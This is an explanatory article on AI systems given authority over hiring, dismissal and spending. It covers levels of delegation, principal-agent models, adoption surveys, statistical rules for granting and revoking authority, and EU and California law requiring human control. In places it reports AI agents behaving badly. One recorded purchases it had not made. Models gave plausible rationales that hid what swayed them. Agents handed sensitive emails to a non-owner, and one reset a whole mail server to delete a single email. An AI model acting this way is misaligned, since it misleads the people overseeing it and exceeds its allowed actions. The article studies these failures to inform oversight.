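# AI systems with authority to hire, fire and spend: delegation and control in organisations

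## What it means to give an AI system authority over staff and money

An AI manager is an AI system that holds authority over people's jobs or an organisation's money. That authority can be as narrow as sorting job applications into two piles, or as wide as running a shop with human staff, as an AI agent does at Andon Market. Software took over parts of managers' work long before it could write text. This is commonly called algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate some or all of the tasks that human managers traditionally did. Digital labour platforms adopted it first, and research on them goes back to a 2015 study of how Uber managed its drivers. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025) describes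 how the practice has since spread to warehouses, factories, shops and hospitals.

### One dismissal at four levels of authority

Suppose a warehouse picker, who collects goods for orders, has worked below the expected rate for three weeks. Her employer must decide whether to keep her.

At the lowest level of authority, the system only advises. It shows a worker's performance figures to her supervisor, who judges whether they matter and asks her what happened. The supervisor may learn that she spent those weeks in an aisle with heavy goods, and then either drops the matter or starts a dismissal. De Micheli and colleagues call this AI-assisted management and give a similar example, a dashboard of performance metrics that a human manager interprets.

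One level up, the system proposes and a person approves. The supervisor now opens a file that recommends dismissal, with the letter ready to sign. Nothing happens to the picker until the supervisor signs it. But the supervisor is now only checking a judgement, not forming one, and most of what they know about the case comes from the software's file, which may not mention the heavy aisle.

At the third level the system acts unless someone vetoes it. The dismissal letter goes out at noon on Friday if nobody has stopped it by then. The same supervisor can still say no, but doing nothing now lets the dismissal go ahead. If the supervisor is ill, busy or unsure, the picker loses the job she would previously have kept.

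At the top level the system decides alone. It ends the contract, switches off her badge and instructs payroll. People are still involved before and after the decision, since somebody chose the target rate and somebody may hear her complaint. Platform workers know this level as deactivation, where the system closes a worker's account and in effect ends the work. European data-protection law restricts decisions that no human takes part in, so an employer there cannot choose this level just to save money.

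The same levels apply to spending. A system can point out that stock is low, draft an order, place the order at the end of the day unless someone cancels it, or buy the goods with a company card and leave a receipt.

Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. De Micheli and colleagues use three grades: assisted management, "augmented" management, where a person gives final approval, and "automated" management, where people intervene little or not at all. The veto case falls somewhere between the last two, which is a reason to give it its own level. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, also has three tiers, but defines them partly by which cases the AI may handle. In his example of a billing department, an AI agent may at first only draft replies to customers. Later it may send a standard reply about an invoice if the ledger matches and nothing in the case calls for a person.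 Later still it may close a whole class of routine cases without prior approval, though it may never waive a charge. As the example suggests, an organisation can give its AI different levels of authority for different tasks. The picker's employer could let the system set her shifts on its own, propose written warnings, and only advise on dismissals.

Holmström worries most that systems move up these levels without anyone deciding that they should. A recommendation turns into an action when somebody gives the software permission to send messages, changes a default, or adds a button that accepts the suggestion in one click. Each change looks like a convenience. He argues that an organisation should treat every step up as a new grant of authority and require separate evidence that the system is fit for it.

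### Principals, agents and who really decides

Economists have a vocabulary for authority that one party uses on behalf of another. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf it is used, such as an owner or a board, and the agent is whoever acts for the principal. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give as examples a board and its management, a chief executive and a division manager, and a supervisor and a worker. As the examples suggest, most people in an organisation are agents to someone above them and principals to someone below. (Computing has its own use of the word: an AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps with tools. The warehouse's site manager is an agent only in the economist's sense.)

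An AI manager has people above and below it in this chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe software that assigns work to drivers as an example of AI delegating to humans. They stress that delegation is more than dividing up a job. Whoever delegates also hands over authority and responsibility, so they must decide who is accountable for the outcome.

Agency loss is the value a principal loses because the agent does not choose as the principal would have. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate may recommend a project because it helps his career or takes less effort to carry out. But a badly chosen target can cause agency loss even when the agent has no such motive. If the warehouse system's target leads it to dismiss a picker whom the owner, knowing about the heavy aisle, would have kept, the owner pays to recruit and train a replacement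 who may be no faster.

The most important distinction for AI managers is Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders formally outrank the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

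Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because she might pick something worse. She is then right to rubber-stamp his proposal, and he has real authority without any formal authority. A superior who is responsible for too many decisions and has too little time to learn about each also loses effective control, but she ends up endorsing many proposals that do not serve her well. Urgency has a similar effect.

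They were writing about people, and only part of the argument carries over to software without further evidence. Deference is sensible if the subordinate is better informed, but whether a hiring or rating system is better informed than a supervisor has to be checked case by case. The point about overload applies to software without that check. A supervisor who gets sixty proposed warnings from a system in the morning and has an hour for them can spend a minute on each. The company's procedures place that system at the second level, where a person approves, but in practice it is close to deciding alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem as one of span of control, the number of subordinates that one manager can handle. They warn against assuming that a person can oversee any number of AI agents without tiring and missing errors.

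Any description of an AI manager therefore needs to give both the level of authority set out in the organisation's rules and the level that people's actual behaviour shows. Surveys mostly capture the level set out in the rules.

### Three kinds of system

"AI" in a personnel department can refer to very different systems. The simplest is a fixed scoring rule that a person writes in advance, such as issuing a warning if a worker's picking rate stays below 90% of target for three weeks. Anyone with access to the rule can read it and dispute it. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* points out that algorithmic management tools need not involve AI, so laws on AI, such as the EU's AI Act, cover only some of them.

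A trained predictor learns from past records. For example, it might use former recruits' applications and later ratings to estimate how well a new applicant would do. Nobody writes its weights by hand, and reading them seldom shows whether it predicts well, so people have to compare its predictions with what happened. It will also tend to repeat the habits of whoever produced the records, such as supervisors who marked down people from the heavy aisle.

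The newest kind is the AI agent built on a language model. It takes a goal in ordinary words and can have access to a company card, an inbox and the staff rota. It pursues that goal through a series of actions, such as reading a complaint, moving a shift, writing to the worker and ordering a part. No one can list in advance everything it might do, so the practical limits on it are its permissions, meaning which accounts it can read, which it can change and how much it can spend. Holmström adds that such systems perform unevenly across similar tasks. A system may summarise records and classify routine cases well, yet mishandle a related exception that has legal consequences while writing just as fluently. He therefore regards a system's success at one step of a process as weak evidence that it will succeed at the next.

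A system's authority does not depend on how clever it is. A three-line rule can close a driver's account with no human involved, while a highly capable AI agent may be allowed only to write drafts. Similarly, in Holmström's view, a deterministic program and a generative one may need much the same controls once either has authority to act. The two kinds can also be combined, as when an AI agent gets a score from a predictor and then applies a fixed rule to it.

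### How common they are

The most-cited figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of them said that their firm had at least one algorithmic management tool. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. The OECD attributes these high figures to its broad definition, which counts a firm if it uses any one of 15 tools, including software that allocates shifts or tracks working time.

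Tools are less common when they affect a worker's livelihood more directly. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% had tools for rewarding good performance and 14% had tools for sanctioning poor performance. The United States differs from the European pattern, as average adoption there was about 90% for all three types of tool (instruction, monitoring and evaluation).

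Other surveys give very different totals. De Micheli and colleagues compare four of them, all from 2024, and conclude that they cannot provide a clear benchmark for the EU. Algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers in one survey and 51.3% in another, while a survey of firms across the EU finds it in just 14.5% of them. Country rankings also differ, with Denmark at the top of one list (70.1%) and below average on another (47%). Much of the variation depends on who answers and what they are asked. A firm may own a tool without using it on every worker, and a question about "a computer programme" that monitors performance is narrower than one about software that "partially or fully" automates the monitoring.

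Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) is more informative because it reports each function separately. It draws on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, the source of the 42.3% figure. Among employees in the EU, 19% report that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. Allocating tasks and determining hours are decisions, though small ones, and they affect people every day.

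None of this separates tools that advise from tools that decide on hiring, pay or dismissal. De Micheli and colleagues judge that most current systems assist or augment human managers, and surveys of personnel departments are consistent with that. SHRM, the American association for human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. Use in Europe looks less organised. In 2026 CIPD, the British professional body for HR, presented a survey of 327 HR professionals in 30 countries, in which 43% described informal use by individuals and 19% said that AI was part of their normal workflows. For talent management, including succession planning and spotting people to promote,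 60% used no AI.

In the newest survey, which is also the closest to the question, the Singapore National Employers Federation polled 1,000 employers in June and July 2026 and found that 740 used AI in HR. Salim (2026) reports in *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so* that 49% of these employers used it for recruitment and 45% for managing performance, compared with 26% for pay and 15% for employees' exits. In 85% of the nearly 3,000 uses the employers described, a person still had to confirm or sign off.

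That leaves around 450 uses without human sign-off. Most were tasks that are high-volume or routine for employers, such as résumé screening and skills assessment. For an applicant, though, rejection at the screening stage is as final as rejection after an interview, and it is the decision that a human is least likely to have looked at. The 85% also needs some caution, because it counts sign-offs that procedures require and does not show how many of them took only a minute.

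Neither the OECD's 15 tools nor Eurofound's three functions include authority to spend, so the surveys are little help in estimating how many organisations have given an AI agent a budget.

### What control means

A principal has control over an AI manager if the principal can see what the system decided, correct the decision, and take back the system's authority (revocation). In the warehouse, this means that the owner can find out that the system dismissed the picker and what data it used. A person can override the decision by cancelling the dismissal, so that she returns to work. Revocation means that the system can no longer dismiss anyone and that someone is ready to do the job in its place.

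An organisation can easily have one of these without the others. It can keep complete logs that nobody reads, or reinstate dismissed pickers one by one without stopping the system from dismissing more. In the Singapore survey, 97% of employers had named someone with authority to step in and change a decision. This helps with correction, but that person still has to notice that something is wrong. The OECD found that 27% of managers who use algorithmic management tools reported trouble following the logic of the decisions, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. In the European survey that CIPD presented, 89% of HR professionals wanted responsibility to stay with humans, but 71% said their organisation had not clearly defined accountability for AI errors.

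Wrong decisions also have to be corrected in time. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or emailing an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as writing a draft. Dismissal is hard to classify this way because an employer can withdraw the dismissal letter a month later, but by then the picker may have missed her rent or taken a worse job.

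Holmström's remedy is a "delegation contract", an internal record rather than a legal agreement. It sets out what the system may do, what evidence it needs before acting and when it must stop and pass the case to a person. The system's authority comes up for renewal after a model update, a policy change or an incident, or when people begin to override the system more or less often than before. At least in principle, the record makes revocation an ordinary event that the organisation has planned for.

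People disagree about how far this authority should go. Some argue that an AI system should make any decision it makes better than people would, including decisions about jobs. Others want people to decide who is hired and dismissed however accurate the software becomes, because they think anyone who takes away a livelihood should be a person who can answer for it. Still others worry less about any single decision than about the cumulative effect, since an organisation that stops making such decisions itself may lose the people, knowledge or will to start again.

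## The case for letting AI systems decide where they decide better

People who want AI systems to hold real authority over staff and money mostly start from an old idea in the economics of organisations, that a decision belongs with whoever has the best information about it. A warehouse owner leaves the rota to a site manager because the manager knows the pickers. If software can read every shift and order and predict from them better than the manager can, then by the same reasoning the software should set the rota. Proponents apply this reasoning to jobs and budgets too.

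Personnel economists and decision researchers also complain that managers are inconsistent and play favourites. Two supervisors may read the same picker's file, and one keeps her while the other dismisses her. Decision researchers call this inconsistency "noise", and it limits how accurate the supervisors can be. If each case has one right answer, one of the two is wrong every time they disagree. So if they disagree on 30% of files, they get at least 15% of their decisions wrong on average, and the owner can work that out without knowing any of the right answers. A supervisor who always spares his friends may be perfectly consistent, but his favouritism leaves the owner with a weaker team. A fixed scoring rule gives identical files identical scores, whoever the supervisor's friends are.

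The argument from consistency applies better to fixed rules and trained predictors than to AI agents built on language models. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that systems based on neural networks may behave differently from one context to the next. A system can also be consistent without being accurate. One that does not account for the heavy aisle makes the same mistake for every picker who works there, whereas ten supervisors would at least make different mistakes. The case therefore has to rest on measured performance, such as how strongly a hiring score correlates with later job performance (its validity) and whether managers who override such scores improve on them. Most holders of the view would accept that, because they want a system's authority to grow or shrink with its measured performance.

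Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, takes the view furthest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Petersson expects "AI-first" companies with essentially no humans to undercut existing firms, and doubts that a future chief operating officer will have many colleagues. He thinks AI could already replace the people who run a vending-machine business, and could do the same at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five. These are guesses based on a year of running small businesses, and he admits that his systems do better in simpler operations. When about 25 journalists sent one of the systems dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Andon Labs is also more cautious in practice than his forecast suggests. It said at the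 launch that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though only "For now", and it formally employs Andon Market's two workers itself, with guaranteed pay.

### How much bias is worth accepting

An agent with better information than its principal may still have different goals, so the principal needs to know how much bias to accept in exchange for that information. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) presents a simple model of this trade-off between an investor and a financial adviser. The model also applies to a warehouse owner and a system that buys stock.

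The right decision is a number x between 0 and 1, here the share of the warehouse to fill for next month. The owner knows only that every value is equally likely, while the agent knows x exactly. If the order is a, the owner loses (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent prefers to order x + b, where b is its bias, so it overstocks by b every time.

An owner who decides alone does best to order 1/2, and her average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083. If she delegates, the agent orders x + b and she loses b². She should therefore delegate if b² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. Even a system that overfills the warehouse by a fifth of its capacity every month gives her a loss of 0.04, about half what she loses by deciding alone.

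*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the principle holds more widely. A principal should delegate to a better-informed agent, rather than ask it for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. For example, if the owner already knows which half of the range x lies in, her loss from guessing drops to 0.021 and she should accept a bias of no more than 0.14. Human inconsistency can cause as much loss as bias. If a manager's orders are right on average but scatter around x with a standard deviation of 0.2, the owner's average loss is 0.04, the same as with a system that has a steady bias of 0.2.

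If the owner in the model keeps the decision and asks the agent what it knows, an agent that prefers full shelves will exaggerate, and an owner who expects this will discount its report. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly tell her only whether x is above or below 0.3. Her average loss is 0.031 if she acts on that report and 0.010 if she delegates. Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off too, unless the conflict is extreme. Taken at face value, these results count against the two middle levels of authority, approval and veto.

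These arguments for delegating, however, assume an agent that distorts its reports to get the decision it wants, which a fixed rule or a trained predictor does not do. If the owner knows that such a system always suggests 0.1 too much, she can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing. The case for delegating to these systems has to rest on something else, such as the time it saves her or the errors that people introduce when they adjust a good recommendation. AI agents are harder to classify. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current ones arguably have no hidden agenda but can still act in ways their users do not want.

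### When the owner does not know the bias

The argument so far assumes that the owner knows b. Herrmann and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for AI systems, and relaxing the assumption can reverse the answer. Suppose b is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The expected loss from delegating is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The owner would lose only 0.083 by guessing, so she does better not to delegate, even though nine systems in ten would have lost her only 0.01.

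The average bias in this example is only 0.19, so an owner who compared it with the threshold of 0.29 would wrongly delegate. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) show in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that the owner's expected loss from giving an AI system full discretion is the square of its average bias plus the variance of her beliefs about that bias. Here the two parts are 0.036 and 0.073, so two-thirds of the expected loss comes from not knowing which system she has. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) describes a related problem with human experts, in which uncertainty about an expert's bias can make it better to keep control and ask for advice, contrary to Dessein's result.

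An owner can delegate but limit what the system may choose. If she knows the system's bias, b, the best limit according to Ottaviani is a cap on orders at 1 − b. This helps only slightly when b is small, lowering the loss from 0.010 to 0.009 at a bias of 0.1. A cap helps far more when she does not know the bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if none of the possible biases is too large, one cap for every system does at least as well as any menu of permissions that depends on what the system reports about itself. A bias of 1 is too large for their formula, but the effect of a cap can be calculated directly. If no order may fill more than 75% of the warehouse, the expected loss in the example falls from 0.109 to about 0.025, and delegation is again much better than guessing.

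This works because the owner knows that the errors tend towards overstocking, and because an order can be made smaller. An employer can limit how many people a system dismisses in a month, but since no one can be partly dismissed, the limit doesn't reduce the harm of each wrongful dismissal.

Herrmann and colleagues argue more generally that a principal could trust an AI system with every decision only if its values matched hers almost perfectly and she also deferred to its beliefs. For a particular kind of decision, she can accept considerable misalignment if the system is accurate enough or can take opportunities that she cannot. Even then, better information alone is not enough to justify delegating. In one of their examples, the agent gets a useful extra clue before choosing, but its preferences are so erratic that the principal still does better by deciding herself.

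### Earning authority in stages

Supporters of delegation reply that an owner can start the system where mistakes do little harm and widen its authority as she learns what b is. Petersson suggests an extreme version of this for large companies, in which they build a "shadow copy" of the firm, let an AI run it alongside the real one, and look for where it fails. A shadow copy has no authority, so its errors do almost no harm, but it can show only what the AI would have decided, not how staff or suppliers would have reacted.

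If the system's bias is fixed, the owner in the example can tell whether it is 0.1 or 1 by comparing one month's order with what she turned out to need. From then on, she keeps the system if the bias is 0.1 and goes back to guessing if it is 1. Her expected loss falls to 0.017 a month, about a fifth of her expected loss from guessing.

*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of authority for AI agents that write code. At the lowest, the agent only suggests changes and needs no track record. In the middle, it edits files without approval for each step, and a person reviews only the claims that are unverified or contested. At the top, it releases software unattended within a set policy. This requires a record that others can replay, and the agent automatically loses the authority if results get worse. An agent earns each level separately for each class of task, and can lose it when the model changes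 to a new version. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats authority more generally as a reversible state that current evidence must keep justifying.

The weak point is rare errors. A system that goes badly wrong in one decision out of a hundred still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 decisions without such an error. Software that screens applicants for a large retailer might process 300 cases in a morning, but an employer who dismisses 20 people a year would need 15 years to reach that number. Herrmann and colleagues concede that learning by trial and error works less well as the stakes rise. Some hiring errors also stay hidden, because an employer sees how its recruits perform but never how the applicants it rejected would have done.

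Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept that an AI agent's authority may grow with evidence, but not beyond a ceiling that only a new grant from the user can move. A good record suggests that the agent is competent, but does not establish that it will resist a malicious instruction hidden in an email, and the agent often produces the test results and logs used to judge it. Evidence therefore determines only how much of the authority below the ceiling is active at any time. Like Holmström, they would reconsider a system's authority when the system changes. They would suspend the old grant if it did not allow for the change, even if every action the system now requests is below the ceiling.

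### A statistical rule for granting authority

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces fixed stages with a sliding weight. The organisation already has a decision process that it has checked independently, which he calls the reference. What it actually does is a blend:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The AI's influence over a decision, α, ranges from 0, where it has none, to 1, where it decides alone. To set α, the organisation lists the possible hidden states of its environment, such as a calm or a falling market, and keeps a probability for each. Every period, it projects the old probabilities forward using an estimate of how likely each state is to follow another. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the weight that the AI's latest evidence gives to that state and rescaling the results so that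 they add up to one. The organisation also keeps a separate score of how reliable the AI has been.

From the probabilities the organisation calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H runs from 0, when the organisation is sure which state it is in, to 1, when it has no idea. D measures how sharply its beliefs have shifted since the last period, and C is the probability-weighted average loss across the states. The rule applies a penalty proportional to α × BaR, plus penalties for ordinary risk, straying from the reference and intervening, and selects the α that does best over time. The AI's stated confidence makes no difference unless something else changes too.

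Dixon tested the rule mainly on simulated trading. When the AI was fragile and eventually failed, the portfolio's largest fall averaged 34.8% if it followed the AI freely, 12.5% under the rule, and 11.8% if it followed the reference alone. When the AI was excellent, the rule reduced yearly growth from 8.9% to 6.1%. If the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that just pulled decisions back towards the reference did slightly better.

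Unlike a portfolio, which can be split 40/60 between two options, a dismissal is all or nothing, so a personnel department would have to blend scores before making the decision. Its reference would often be the judgement of the same managers whose inconsistency was the reason for letting AI decide.

The treatment of rare large errors is a more serious limitation. The formula includes a disaster only if somebody has listed it as a possible state and put a figure on the loss. Even then, the disaster may have little effect on the result. Take a normal state with no loss and a disaster with a loss of 100 and a probability of 1%. The expected loss C is 1. But the organisation is nearly sure that things are normal, so H is only 0.08, and with stable beliefs BaR is also 0.08, about a twelfth of the expected loss. Dixon says other risk measures could replace this one, and a measure that gave more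 weight to the worst listed state would handle the example better. The organisation would still need a fixed ceiling like Zhang and Zhang's to guard against errors that nobody has listed.

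## The case for keeping hiring and dismissal in human hands

An owner who compares a system's losses with her own is asking what serves her best, but the picker's interests are different. The picker did not choose the system, gains nothing when it is right about somebody else, and can lose her income because of one wrong decision. Trade unions, human-rights researchers and some legal scholars start from the picker's interests, and many of them conclude that a person should make the decision to hire or dismiss. Some of their arguments would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than people, while others depend on how well the software works.

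### Reasons from someone who can answer questions

One argument is that an employer who takes away someone's livelihood owes them an explanation from a person they can question. *From Hire to Fire*, an article by Diez in the University of Miami's business law review, describes an Amazon Flex delivery driver whom an automated system dismissed in 2021 after years of high performance. When the driver complained, the replies were generic and automated. A driver in that position can't find out which event or number led to the dismissal, and so can't contest it.

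A chance to rebut a decision matters if many decisions are wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. The figures are self-reported and include no comparison with human managers, but they suggest that deactivated workers often have a good defence.

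Software that applies a fixed rule can explain its decision exactly, for example by reporting that a picker's rate stayed below 90% of target for three weeks. But the rule can't establish whether 90% is a fair target in the heavy aisle. AI agents can discuss that question fluently, but their explanations can be misleading. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites experiments in which an irrelevant detail, the position of the right option in earlier examples, swayed a language model's answers. The model then gave a plausible rationale that never mentioned it. The paper argues that such a rationale only resembles an explanation, so the principal can't treat it as a report of how the model reached its decision.

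People rationalise as well. A supervisor who dislikes the picker can cite her picking rate and leave out the dislike. Those who make this argument say the difference is that others can question the supervisor about her explanation, compare it with what she told colleagues, and punish her if she lied. She may also change her mind during the conversation, when she hears about the aisle. An AI agent could in principle hold that conversation too, so this last point counts mostly against fixed rules and trained predictors.

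### Responsibility and the duties of an agent

Cheong and colleagues argue that today's AI agents cannot reliably fulfil four of the duties that American agency law imposes on people who act on behalf of someone else, the principal. Loyalty means acting only in the principal's interest. Disclosure means telling the principal what she would want to know. Care means working as competently and diligently as others in the same role normally do. Obedience means staying within the authority granted, following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones.

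Loyalty fails partly because other parties besides the employer shape the system. The company that trained the model, the one that hosts it and the developer who built the product all have their own interests. In one experiment that Cheong and colleagues cite, most of the 23 language models tested as shopping advisers recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A recruiting system could similarly favour candidates from its vendor's own job board. Outsiders can also take control of a system. In another case, AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent.

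AI agents can act carelessly and inconsistently. One reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and in tests of 14 leading agents, 18 months of gains in accuracy did not bring a matching improvement in consistency from one run to the next. There is also no professional standard for judging whether an agent has taken enough care. Courts can judge a lawyer against what a competent lawyer would have done, because licensing exams, professional codes and past malpractice cases have established what that is. Benchmark scores rank AI models but don't define how a careful agent would handle a dismissal.

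Much of this could change, as the words "not ready" in the paper's title suggest. AI agents have improved quickly, and better ways of verifying who is giving an instruction would help with both loyalty and obedience. The paper's point about deterrence is more durable. Human agents behave well partly because their income, reputation and freedom are at stake. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability does not make it careful. Holding the companies behind it liable is difficult when several of them influenced the outcome and few kept usable records.

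But an agent owes these four duties to the principal, who here is the warehouse owner. A personnel manager who loyally carries out a harsh policy breaches no duty of loyalty, even if the picker suffers for it. So when it comes to dismissal, the duties mainly give owners a reason to delegate carefully, and they protect workers only indirectly.

Workers can still sue when an employer delegates these decisions to software because, as Diez stresses, existing employment law still applies. The tutoring company iTutorGroup, for example, paid $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. But automation removes the particular person who has something to lose at the moment of decision. Rather than a ban, Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing legal duties among the companies in the supply chain, with strict liability for some kinds of harm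 and a lighter burden of proof for victims when the defendant holds the evidence.

### Mercy and the power to refuse

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said "Bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The argument behind the slogan is that human supervisors can use discretion. A supervisor can decide not to dismiss a worker, perhaps because the worker's child is ill, even when the worker's record justifies dismissal under the rules. The supervisor can also refuse an order from above. An owner who wants to dismiss everyone who joined a union needs the cooperation of several managers, any of whom might object or disclose the plan, but may need to give only one instruction to an AI manager.

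In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that the food-delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts if they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A human dispatcher with discretion could have distinguished riders who were ill from those who were unreliable.

Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Market, dismissed a worker in August 2026 for chronic lateness. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) presents this as the first time an AI fired a human, although platforms' software had been closing drivers' accounts for years. This case is less clear-cut because many human managers would have dismissed the worker too. Someone who makes the argument from mercy can still object, because a human manager would have been free to overlook the lateness.

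Mercy relies on the same discretion as favouritism. A supervisor who spares a warehouse picker with a sick child may not spare one she dislikes, and the second picker can fairly complain. Some of what looks like mercy is just better information. An employer can write an exception for illness into a rule, or adjust the target for an aisle of heavy goods, and then apply it to everybody. Discretion is then needed only for the hard cases that nobody foresaw.

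The argument from refusal holds up better, at least for now. AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Cheong and colleagues report that people can get around these safeguards fairly easily. Even a system that always refused unlawful orders could still carry out the many legal ones that a decent manager might resist.

### What European law forbids

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which covers job applicants as well as employees. It applies to decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to the law firm TLT, an organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person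 can still demand that a human intervene.

The EU Court of Justice has made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign each one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), known as the SCHUFA case, a woman whose loan application had failed challenged the scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision to reject her. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it made no difference that people at the bank might have been involved. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it binds organisations even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making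 the (automated) decisions?* explains.

The case was about credit, but its reasoning readily applies to hiring. If a company sells aptitude scores to a retailer whose recruiters reject nearly everyone below 60, that company is probably making automated decisions about applicants. Dutch courts have already applied Article 22 to drivers for Uber and Ola. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening the article, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change from a draft compromise.

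The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter but covers only people who work through digital platforms, about 43 million in the EU. Its central rule, as Simet and Bacciarelli summarise it, is that only a human being can decide to suspend or dismiss these workers. Platform workers also gain the right to human review of other significant decisions and the right to contest decisions about their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

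Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, as Haász reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of them, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had still not published a draft the day before the deadline. The Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, but until national laws are in place, most platform workers have to rely on Article 22.

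The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act does not itself reserve the final decision for a human, so under this law a system with good oversight could still act on its own.

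These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them for employment systems until December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on fixed dates on 7 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records a vote in Parliament on 16 June. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that both institutions meant to finish before August. If they did, employers do not yet have these duties.

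### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California has tried to adopt a similar rule for ordinary employees. Its first attempt, a 2025 bill called SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), employers could still have relied "primarily" on such a system if a human reviewer examined its output and gathered any other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected that the bill required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and failed to address misuse directly.

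Unions came back with a narrower bill, SB 947, and told Newsom that AI laws would affect their support for any presidential campaign (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored it with the Teamsters union, describes it as part of a package to "ensure human control over this technology". Two other laws on the unions' list reserve entire roles for people by requiring licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical care and public-school employees to be human.

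SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces in *SB 947* (2026), again forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for discipline or dismissal. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use the output. The worker gets a written notice with the name or details of a human contact, and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The law also forbids employers to use such systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and to act against them, which covers the owner who wants to get rid of union members.

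If a case reaches the state's labour commissioner or a court and there is evidence that a system played a part, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof helps the worker, but the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. Workers must also rely mainly on the commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up their cases, because lawmakers removed an earlier provision that let workers sue for damages themselves.

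Lawmakers also removed deactivation from the main duties, so the law probably does little for drivers whom a platform treats as self-employed. The EU's strictest rule protects these same workers. SB 947's rules on human review don't cover job applicants, though California has separate rules against discrimination by hiring software.

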